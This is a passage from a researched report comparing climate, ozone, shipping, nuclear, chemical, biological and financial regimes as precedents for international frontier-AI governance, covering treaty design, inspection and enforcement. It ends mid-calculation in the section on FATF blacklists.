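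Compliance with the procedural duties has also been poor. Most countries missed the February 2025 deadline for their 2035 pledges, and UNEP's 2026 report counted new pledges from only about two thirds of countries. Regular reviews were supposed to make each round of pledges stronger than the last, but Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment, finds that collective action has "essentially stalled" for five years. It projects 2.6°C of warming if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as its projection a year earlier.

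These figures do not prove that a stricter treaty would have done better, since a treaty with penalties might have had few members or none. UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions, and solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts. It is hard to establish how much of this the agreement caused, but the agreement did bring nearly every country into one system, which Kyoto never did.

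An executive agreement is also easy to leave. President Donald Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in November 2020, Joe Biden brought it back in February 2021, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, in January 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that the second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026 and that a separate American exit from the 1992 convention is due in 2027. Only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention before rejoining Paris. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that the American exit from Paris would add about 0.1°C to projected warming.

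### How the ozone agreements combined the two

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Governments began with the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which committed them to research and to exchanging information but did not limit any chemical. Although the Vienna Convention was weaker than the Montreal Protocol, it took longer to enter into force. The convention took three and a half years, until September 1988, while the protocol, adopted on 16 September 1987, took less than 16 months, until 1 January 1989.

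The Montreal Protocol required parties to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to freeze their use of three halons, chemicals found in fire extinguishers. To enter into force, it needed ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals, a condition in one respect stricter than Kyoto's. The protocol still took effect without a long delay, so conditions of this kind do not always slow an agreement down.

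Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol made staying outside the treaty costly. Parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year, and later had to restrict exports to them and imports of products that contained the chemicals. A country that refused to join would lose access to most of the market for CFCs and for goods such as refrigerators. The restrictions also benefited members, because manufacturers could otherwise have moved production to a non-member and sold the same products back.

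The protocol combined trade restrictions with help for poorer countries. It gave them ten more years to comply, but China and India still stayed out because they doubted they could afford substitutes. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, financed by richer countries, to cover the extra costs. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion for projects.

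Article 2 lets the parties speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list through an "adjustment". If they try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt it by a qualified majority vote. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after the treaty's depositary notifies them, without new ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

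The parties used both methods on the same day at a meeting in London in June 1990. Their adjustment, which replaced the 50 per cent cut in the original CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, took effect in March 1991, about eight months later. Their amendment, which added new chemicals and the fund, took effect in August 1992, after 25 months. The two texts differed in content, so ratification may not explain the whole 17-month gap, but it probably explains most of it. In 1992 the parties brought the CFC deadline forward again, to 1996.

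The Montreal Protocol also did not need international inspectors to enforce its rules. Parties report their own production and trade, and a committee examines the reports. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, the parties restricted its exports of ozone-depleting chemicals and tied financial help to a plan for closing its factories, which stopped production in 2000. Scientists can also check the reported totals by measuring the chemicals in the air. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) reported that someone was making the banned chemical again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell.

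The Montreal Protocol has been very successful. All UN member states have joined, and parties have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. In 2022, the protocol's scientific panel expected the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

### Why Montreal was an easier case

Several conditions made the ozone problem easier than climate change. Few companies made CFCs, and DuPont alone produced about a quarter of the world's supply. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, so American companies wanted foreign competitors to face similar rules. DuPont and its rivals could develop substitutes and expected to sell them. In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica every spring, which gave governments a visible reason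 to hurry.

The Montreal Protocol's benefits were also unusually large compared with its costs. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reproduces official American estimates that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. If the United States had made the cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. Sunstein also cites an estimate that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. Later research puts the damage from climate change much higher, so the estimate of Kyoto's benefits now looks too low, but American officials had estimates of this kind when they decided.

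Some of the Montreal Protocol's early success may owe little to its enforcement. In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), Murdoch and Sandler studied the cuts in CFC emissions that 61 countries made in the late 1980s. They found that the cuts fit the pattern expected if each country had acted in its own interest. This explanation applies less well to the complete phase-out that followed, and especially to China and India, which joined only after the other parties had offered money.

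Frontier AI resembles CFCs in that a few companies make it. But a developer that stops training a dangerous model can't be sure of having a safer substitute to sell for the same purposes, and governments expect much larger economic and military gains from AI than anyone expected from CFCs.

### Barrett's argument about joining and complying

The economist Scott Barrett offers a more general explanation in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). No world government can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider loses by joining. Barrett criticises Kyoto for trying to punish members that missed their targets while doing nothing to make membership worthwhile. Harsher penalties under such a treaty may lead more countries to stay out, so drafters need to address participation and compliance together.

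A simplified version of his model shows how hard this is. Suppose there are 100 identical countries. If one cuts its pollution, it pays $250 million, and every country, itself included, gains $100 million. No country will cut alone, because it would lose a net $150 million. If all 100 cut, each would gain a net $9.75 billion.

Three countries can form a stable group. Each receives $300 million in benefits and pays $250 million. If one left, the other two would lose money by continuing and would stop, so all three have a reason to stay. But a fourth country has no reason to join, because it already receives $300 million at no cost and would net only $150 million if it joined and paid its share. The treaty ends up with 3 members out of 100, even though every country would be far better off if all of them joined.

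Trade restrictions can change the outcome. Suppose each member stops trading with outsiders, which costs every outsider $5 million per member. Joining still means a net loss of $150 million on pollution cuts, but it now saves a country $5 million for each existing member. With 10 members, the saving is only $50 million and outsiders stay away. The tipping point is 30 members, above which the saving exceeds $150 million and every outsider wants to join. A condition that delays entry into force until enough states have ratified can help countries reach that point, because nobody has to bear the costs while the group is still too small.

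Members that restrict trade give up cheap imports or export sales, a loss the example leaves out, and they may decide not to carry out the threat. The Montreal Protocol's restrictions were credible partly because they covered few goods and protected members' own producers. Restrictions for climate change would have to cover far more goods, since companies use fossil fuels to make or transport almost everything.

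### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus tested a broader trade penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). He defines a club as a group of countries that share a benefit and can exclude those that don't contribute to it. Members of his climate club would agree on a minimum domestic carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He preferred a uniform tariff to a charge on the carbon in each product because such a charge is complicated to calculate and too small to persuade many countries to join.

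Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and let each join a climate club if membership would leave it better off. He tried carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a tonne, with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no club with substantial emission cuts was stable at any of these prices. At the two lower prices, tariffs of a few per cent brought in all or nearly all the regions. At $100 a tonne, most regions stayed outside even with a 10 per cent tariff.

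A hypothetical example helps explain why the carbon price matters so much. A country sells $100 billion of goods a year to club members, so a 3 per cent tariff costs it up to $3 billion. At a carbon price of $25, its companies cut emissions by 40 million tonnes. They make the cheapest cuts first, so the average cost per tonne is about half the carbon price. The total is about $500 million, so joining is clearly worthwhile. At $100, they cut four times as much at four times the average cost, for a total of $8 billion. Quadrupling the carbon price makes joining 16 times as expensive but leaves the tariff unchanged, so the country would rather pay the tariff.

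A club of this kind could work with moderate obligations but fail with demanding ones unless it imposed a larger penalty. The results also depend on assumptions that may not hold. Current trade law would probably not allow the tariff, so Nordhaus proposes changing the law to permit it and forbid retaliation, which would require another difficult international agreement. Without that agreement, a large economy outside the club could retaliate with its own tariffs.

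### The shipping charge

Governments' recent attempt to put a binding price on emissions from ships shows what can happen when the largest economy is among the opponents. In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, approved a draft Net-Zero Framework. IMO (2025) describes it as the first in the world to combine mandatory emissions limits and pricing across an entire industry. The framework would apply to ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce 85 per cent of the carbon dioxide from international shipping.

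The draft sets two limits on the greenhouse gases a ship may emit per unit of energy, one stricter than the other. A ship that exceeds them has to cover its excess with units it has saved or bought from cleaner ships, or pay into a fund. *IMO approves new GHG rules, punishes shipowners using oil bunkers* (Lin, 2025) gives the charges as $100 to $380 a tonne. The lower charge applies to emissions between the two limits, and the higher charge applies to emissions above the looser limit. A ship with 3,000 tonnes in the first band and 1,000 in the second would owe $680,000.

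The legal route was designed for speed. The framework would become part of an annex to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, whose 108 parties register 97 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage. IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 83), 7 to 11 April 2025* (2025) explains that the rules would take effect through "tacit acceptance" 16 months after adoption. Under this procedure, an amendment counts as accepted unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's tonnage, object in time. A government that does nothing therefore helps bring the amendment into force, whereas its inaction would delay an ordinary treaty. Ports can also apply MARPOL to ships from countries outside it, so a shipowner gains little by registering in one of those countries.

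But adopting the amendment still required the support of two thirds of the parties voting. The United States threatened governments that supported it. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond (2025), the measures under consideration included limits on access to American ports, visa restrictions, sanctions and port fees. Barrett and Nordhaus want members to use penalties like these against outsiders, but here an opponent threatened to use them to stop others from joining.

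The October 2025 meeting adjourned without voting on adoption. WorldPorts' *IMO* (2025) reports that 57 countries voted to adjourn for a year, on a motion reportedly from Saudi Arabia, and 49 voted against. The 57 included some that had supported the framework in April, according to Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025). An adjournment needs only a simple majority. If the same 106 countries had voted on adoption, the framework would have needed 71 votes, 22 more than the number that opposed the delay. University College London's account of the talks, in India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*, calls American and Saudi pressure central but not the full explanation for the adjournment.

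Atchison (2025), in *IMO*, describes how opponents also pushed to replace the fast procedure with explicit acceptance in case the vote went through. This would have meant waiting for two thirds of the parties to approve the amendment one by one.

A second attempt failed on 4 December 2026. Most parties, including the EU, China, Brazil and small island states, still backed the framework, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). But they did not reconvene the adjourned session or vote. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, argued that forcing a decision could make it harder to agree afterwards on guidelines, verification and certification. His concern is reasonable because national authorities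 would have to enforce the rules, but avoiding a vote gives a determined minority more influence than the voting rules do.

Governments instead approved an outline for a new text. Carbon Brief reports that the outline replaces the two limits with one, which would split in two at an unspecified later date. Companies could also comply by investing in projects to clean up shipping. Those investments might earn a return, so a shipowner might profit from missing the target. The rules would enter into force in 2029 instead of 2027, and the first compliance period would start in 2030.

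Talks on the new text resume in April 2027, and a lower charge would not satisfy some opponents. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations consider any compulsory payment outside the scope of the MARPOL annex. If that view prevailed, supporters would need another legal basis for the charge, perhaps a new treaty, and would lose the tacit acceptance that was supposed to bring it into force quickly.

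## How did nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors get their powers?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Altman and many others cite as a model for AI, gained its inspection powers in stages over 40 years. Governments founded it in 1957 with little to inspect. In the early 1970s they gave it access to the declared nuclear material of states without nuclear weapons, but they did not equip it to look systematically for undeclared material until 1997. An American plan to create a much stronger body in one step had failed in 1946. Chemical weapons inspectors started with broad rights, but only after about 13 years of negotiation. The treaty against biological weapons took less than four years to negotiate and still has no inspectors.

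| Agreement | From proposal to signature | From signature to entry into force | Inspection rights at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | 2 years 10 months (1953–56) | 9 months (1957) | Mainly projects that the agency supported |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 2 years 10 months (1965–68) | 1 year 8 months (1970) | Declared nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 years 8 months (1968–72) | 2 years 11 months (1975) | None |
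| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 13 years (1980–93) | 4 years 3 months (1997) | Declared sites, and any other site at a member's request |

The starting dates are debatable. The table counts the Non-Proliferation Treaty from the first American draft, although Ireland had raised the idea at the UN in 1958. Regardless of the starting date, the treaty took effect sooner after signature than the Biological Weapons Convention, even though the treaty required inspections and the convention did not.

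### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect other nuclear activities. Violators would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working.

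The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, with states destroying their bombs first and agreeing on controls later, and it refused to give up its veto. Under the American plan, it would have had to open its territory and abandon its bomb programme while the United States still had a monopoly. The commission endorsed the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not proceed without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

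Historians disagree about how much the plan's own terms were to blame. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of these works, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. In another, Zaidi and Dafoe also point to the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. They add that between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the bomb made governments seriously consider ideas they would normally have dismissed as naive.

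That shock helped the United States propose a very powerful body within a year, but the state that was behind still found the terms unacceptable. A treaty that halted frontier AI training would raise the same difficulty for whichever country was behind at the time.

### How the IAEA grew

President Dwight Eisenhower tried a more modest approach in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953. He proposed an agency that would receive uranium from the nuclear powers and distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming. The agency would promote nuclear technology and check that nobody diverted its help to military use. Governments approved the agency's statute in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957.

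The inspectors' rights on paper included access at all times to all relevant places and data, but only for projects that the agency supported and facilities that states chose to place under its supervision. The United States and the Soviet Union mostly preferred to supply their partners directly, so the planned uranium bank never became important, which left the agency with little to inspect.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 changed this. It recognised five nuclear powers, and every other member promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of checks, on all its peaceful nuclear material. In exchange, according to Klein and Patrick's *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the nuclear powers agreed to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology.

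Disagreement over inspection delayed the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but only by about five months. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts with the article on safeguards left blank, largely because Western European governments wanted their own nuclear organisation, Euratom, to do the inspecting. The two powers filled the gap in January 1968. After the treaty entered into force in March 1970, negotiators needed only about a year to agree on a standard safeguards agreement, but each state then had to conclude its own, which often took much longer.

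The superpowers could move quickly because they were designing inspections for other countries. Neither had to accept compulsory safeguards, and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other's weapons and both saw restraint by other countries as a shared interest.

### What nuclear inspectors measure

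Safeguards work like an audit of a warehouse. Inspectors compare the material that should be in a plant with the material they find:

missing material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of enriched uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg. It should then hold 520 kg. If inspectors measure 517 kg, they have to decide whether the missing 3 kg is due to measurement error or theft. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb.

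The audit is less exact in a large plant. If a factory processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements could be off by 1 per cent, the margin of error would be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and seals that show tampering.

A more serious weakness was that the audit covered only the material a state declared. Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site at Tuwaitha. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret enrichment programme, part of it at Tuwaitha. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) attributes the discovery partly to intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

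The IAEA's governing board responded by approving the model text of the Additional Protocol in May 1997, six years after the discovery. A state that accepts the protocol must report on activities such as uranium mining, nuclear research and the manufacture of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there. They can also swab surfaces for particles that would reveal undeclared enrichment.

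The Additional Protocol is optional. More than 140 states have brought it into force. Iran has never ratified it, but applied it provisionally from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, stopping both times when relations with Western governments broke down. Provisional application gave inspectors access quickly, but Iran could easily withdraw it.

### What the agency can do when a state refuses

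The IAEA can inspect, but it has little power to penalise. Its board can suspend technical help, and the General Conference of all its members can suspend a violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote if the board recommends it. For anything more, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains, the board has to refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto these measures to protect itself or an ally. The Council imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, after the board reported it that February, but took no action after the board reported Syria in 2011 over a suspected secret reactor.

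Iran is also the agency's hardest current case. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors into those sites since. According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the agency had recorded 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent before the attack, not far below the 90 per cent typical of weapons. That stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's 25 kg threshold.

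Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but by November 2026 they had been unable to do so for about 17 months. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged power plant at Bushehr (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The agency does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran disclosed just before the strikes. Inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing began.

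Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council in October 2026 that granting access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran does not deny this. It has told the agency it will resume full cooperation when conditions allow, but cannot discuss inspections while the US president is threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. It also wants assurances that nobody will misuse the agency's information about Iran's programme.

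Iran has an obvious interest in hiding its stockpile, so its stated reasons may not be its real ones. But the worry about misuse also applies to AI. A treaty like MIRI's draft would let members destroy hardware as a last resort, so a government might fear that declaring its data centres would give others a list of targets.

### Chemical weapons inspectors

Diplomats in Geneva began formal work on a chemical weapons treaty in 1980 and finished in September 1992. Verification was among the main obstacles. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections at short notice almost anywhere, and many observers thought it expected the Soviet Union to reject the idea. The Soviet government accepted the principle in 1987. American officials then became more concerned about their own secret military sites and sought limits on the inspectors. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the new treaty would require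 both powers to open their territory to inspection, which probably largely explains why the talks took so much longer.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, needed 65 ratifications to take effect, and entered into force in April 1997. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checks commercial chemical plants and has verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that members declared. The United States finished destroying the last of these in July 2023.

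Members can also request a "challenge inspection" of any site on another member's territory. That state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The inspected state can still protect secrets by covering equipment or limiting access to some rooms, and it has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them through the perimeter.

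As of July 2025, no member had used this power, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor had any member requested the convention's formal investigation into an alleged use of chemical weapons. The OPCW has instead sent ad hoc missions to Syria, Britain, Ukraine and other countries under decisions of its governing bodies or other provisions of the convention.

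A government that demands a challenge inspection risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and may face a demand in return. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have taken that risk in April 2018, after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, instead of launching airstrikes. The threat of a challenge inspection may deter violations even if no one requests one, but because no one has, there is no evidence either way. The threat clearly did not deter Syria, which joined the convention in 2013 and continued to use chemical weapons.

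Practical problems might also hinder a challenge inspection. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not designated the airports or border crossings where inspectors could enter, although the convention requires it. Twenty members, perhaps including some of those 51, had not given the OPCW adequate information about visas. Having to wait for visas would make the inspectors' right of access at 12 hours' notice less useful.

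The OPCW can impose a mild penalty itself. Its members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them in July 2026, after a change of government, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). But the OPCW depends on the states it supervises for money. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that it was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its dues, and might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria.

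### Biological weapons without inspectors

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968 because a ban on chemical weapons looked too difficult. President Richard Nixon renounced the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in 1971, and governments agreed on the text before the end of that year. The treaty bans the weapons outright, but a member that suspects another of cheating can only consult that member or complain to the Security Council.

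The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia admitted the programme's existence in 1992. The convention had no inspectorate to look for it, but inspectors might not have found it anyway, given how much the IAEA missed in Iraq.

Governments began trying to add inspections in 1995 and had a draft protocol by 2001. The United States rejected it that July, arguing that the inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, explains that the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon, so an observer may not be able to tell which one a laboratory is working on. Some specialists now think true verification may be impossible.

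President Trump unexpectedly told the UN in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". No detailed plan followed. At an American event in Geneva that December, officials talked at length about AI but barely mentioned verification, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are now close to agreeing to discuss verification again. A working group created in 2022 failed to finish its report in December 2025, and governments gave it three more weeks of meetings in 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by August, delegates had settled almost all the clauses on what verification talks might cover. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned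 that the whole process could collapse without a deal. The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* (2026).

Even if the talks succeed, they will not create inspectors. The draft described by The Trench would set up another working group to develop verification measures, possibly including binding ones, and the wider package has to go to a review conference in 2027. Governments chose the quicker treaty more than 50 years ago, and they are still negotiating over whether and how to start adding the verification it left out.

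### What the inspected states got in return

States without nuclear weapons accepted inspections partly to get reactors, fuel and training. The chemical convention also promises cooperation on peaceful chemistry, and it restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, much as the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs. American chemical companies, which stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out, lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention. The biological convention promises access to technology too, but it has no inspections, so governments can't make that access conditional on passing one. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies controls on transfers of materials and technology as one of the most contested issues in the current talks.

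An AI body could offer chips, computing power or access to models. Hatz describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which would combine domestic regulation of frontier AI with shared benefits and restrictions on supplies to states that stay out. The IAEA's early years suggest that an international body could be left with little to offer. Nuclear suppliers bypassed the agency's uranium bank, and the United States could likewise continue to supply chips through arrangements such as Pax Silica. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that even under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states and groups of suppliers, rather than the IAEA, control exports.

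### Are AI chips like uranium?

Advanced chips resemble fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, in ways that matter to inspectors. They are physical objects, developers need them in large quantities, and only a few companies can make them. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues see this as an advantage of controlling chips rather than data or algorithms. Baker argues that verifying an AI agreement might be no harder than some nuclear verification that governments have managed, if inspectors focus on chips and develop the methods in advance.

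The audit used for uranium would work for chips, because every chip a company buys must be in its data centres, sold, scrapped or missing. Removing uranium from a plant also reduces the stock there, but a thief can copy a trained model's weights and leave the original in place, so an audit would not reveal the theft. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of copying has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. They also note that chips, which are not radioactive, are harder to detect than uranium.

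Inspectors also learn little about how chips are used from knowing where they are. The enrichment level of uranium shows how close it is to weapons grade, but the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly argues that inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes but have no equivalent measure of AI models' capabilities. In this respect, data centres are more like pharmaceutical laboratories, which posed a problem that negotiators on biological weapons could not solve.

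An AI inspectorate would also have to keep lowering its limits on chips as algorithms improved. The IAEA can use the same uranium threshold for decades because the amount needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes little.

Critics in Hatz's review raise political objections too. Private companies dominate AI, while governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. AI also develops faster than institutions usually respond, and no event has united governments as Hiroshima did. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) replies that the leading states already agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security. That may be true, but both superpowers understood the atomic bomb's danger in 1946 and still could not agree on who should give up what first.

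Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, shows which designs failed and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but Hatz's method favours this conclusion. The review included only works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, so works that simply reject the analogy were unlikely to be among the 43. Even within that group, most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress the model's limits.

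The nuclear and chemical regimes also differ in whom they inspect, though this difference gets less attention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) groups the two together as the strongest precedents for enforceable AI rules. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty required inspections in countries without nuclear weapons and exempted those that had them. An equivalent for AI would inspect countries such as Brazil or Norway and exempt American and Chinese developers. To inspect the leading developers, an AI body would need the United States and China to accept inspection themselves, as the superpowers had to under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That convention took 17 years from the start of formal talks to entry into force.

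The superpowers once accepted intrusive inspections of their own nuclear forces with less delay. They signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987, after six years of interrupted talks, and it entered into force within six months. The treaty eliminated a class of missiles, and each side sent inspectors to the other's bases without involving an international body. Only two governments had to agree, and their inspectors were counting missiles and launchers, which are much easier to identify than a dangerous training run.

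*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that an AI agency could likewise start small and strengthen its safeguards over time. The IAEA did this, but it took 14 years from its founding to reach the standard safeguards agreement of 1971, and another 26 to reach the Additional Protocol. The protocol also came only after Iraq was found to have hidden nuclear activities under the earlier rules.

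## Can a body without a treaty enforce its rules?

A body without a treaty can enforce its rules if banks, investors or national regulators punish violations for it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which writes rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes safety standards for banks, both rely on such outside enforcement. Neither body's rules bind states in international law, so no legislature had to ratify them. They are the strongest counterexamples to a trade-off between speed and power. But each body had existed for more than ten years before ignoring its rules carried a significant penalty.

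| Body | Founded | First major rules | First strong pressure to comply | Who imposes the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | End of 1974 | Capital standard of 1988 | National rules in force by the end of 1992 | National bank regulators |
| FATF | July 1989 | 40 recommendations of 1990 | Blacklist of 2000, replaced by the present lists in 2010 | Banks and investors, under pressure from national regulators |

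### From a recommendation to a closed bank account

The G7 created the FATF at its Paris summit in July 1989. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) lists the founders as the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other rich countries. They agreed quickly on what governments should do, and FATF's *Annual Report 1990* (1990) already contained 40 recommendations on national laws, the duties of banks and cooperation between countries. At first, the members rejected blacklists and relied on reviewing one another. They published their first list of uncooperative countries in 2000 and introduced the present system ten years later.

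Under this system, experts from other governments and international organisations evaluate each country about once a decade. They read its laws, visit, and grade both the laws and how well they work in practice. A country with too many failing grades gets time to improve. If it does too little, the FATF can place it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, with an action plan and deadlines. The FATF puts the worst cases on the "blacklist" and asks other governments to require extra checks on transactions with them or to take countermeasures.

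FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 countries and territories on the grey list in June 2026. The FATF removed four of them on 30 October, including Monaco after 28 months on the list and the Democratic Republic of the Congo after four years. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar remain on the blacklist. *International cooperation*, from the Finnish financial supervisor FIN-FSA, reports that the FATF also warned Vietnam it would consider further steps if progress did not improve by the next meeting.

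A grey-listing matters because national regulators expect banks to take notice, even though it does not prohibit any transaction. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that the US Treasury's financial crimes unit told American banks to consider the FATF's position when they review their own policies. Banks have reason to listen because failures in money laundering controls can lead to large fines. In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, the political scientist Julia Morse said that these fines came to nearly $2 billion in 2021, and that Standard Chartered had to pay $1.1 billion in a single case that also involved sanctions breaches.

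In an example with invented figures, an American bank earns $200,000 a year from handling dollar payments for a bank in a small country. Checking the payments costs $50,000, and a one-in-2,000 chance of a $100 million fine costs another $50,000 on average, which leaves a profit of $100,000. If a grey-listing triples the cost of the checks and doubles the risk of a fine, the American bank loses $50,000 a year. It would probably close the account, but it would keep one that earned $2 million.

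Banks in the listed country then pay more for cross-border payments or lose access to them. According to Morse, they often respond by pressing their own government for stricter regulation, which is unusual for any industry.

### Did the lists change laws?

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) argues that this market pressure significantly increased the number of states that made terrorist financing a crime. The UN Security Council had already ordered every state to do so in a binding resolution in September 2001. But Morse told the UCLA Burkle Center that only about 20 countries had strong laws in 2009, the year before the present lists began, and that more than 100 had them about six years later.

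Morse compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries adopted such laws. After 60 months, almost all the listed countries had one, compared with about 25 per cent of the others. She also found that listed countries were eight times as likely to adopt one. If this means that they acted at eight times the rate, the two results roughly agree, because the expected share of listed countries with a strong law after 60 months would be

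1 − (1 − 0.25)⁸ ≈ 90%

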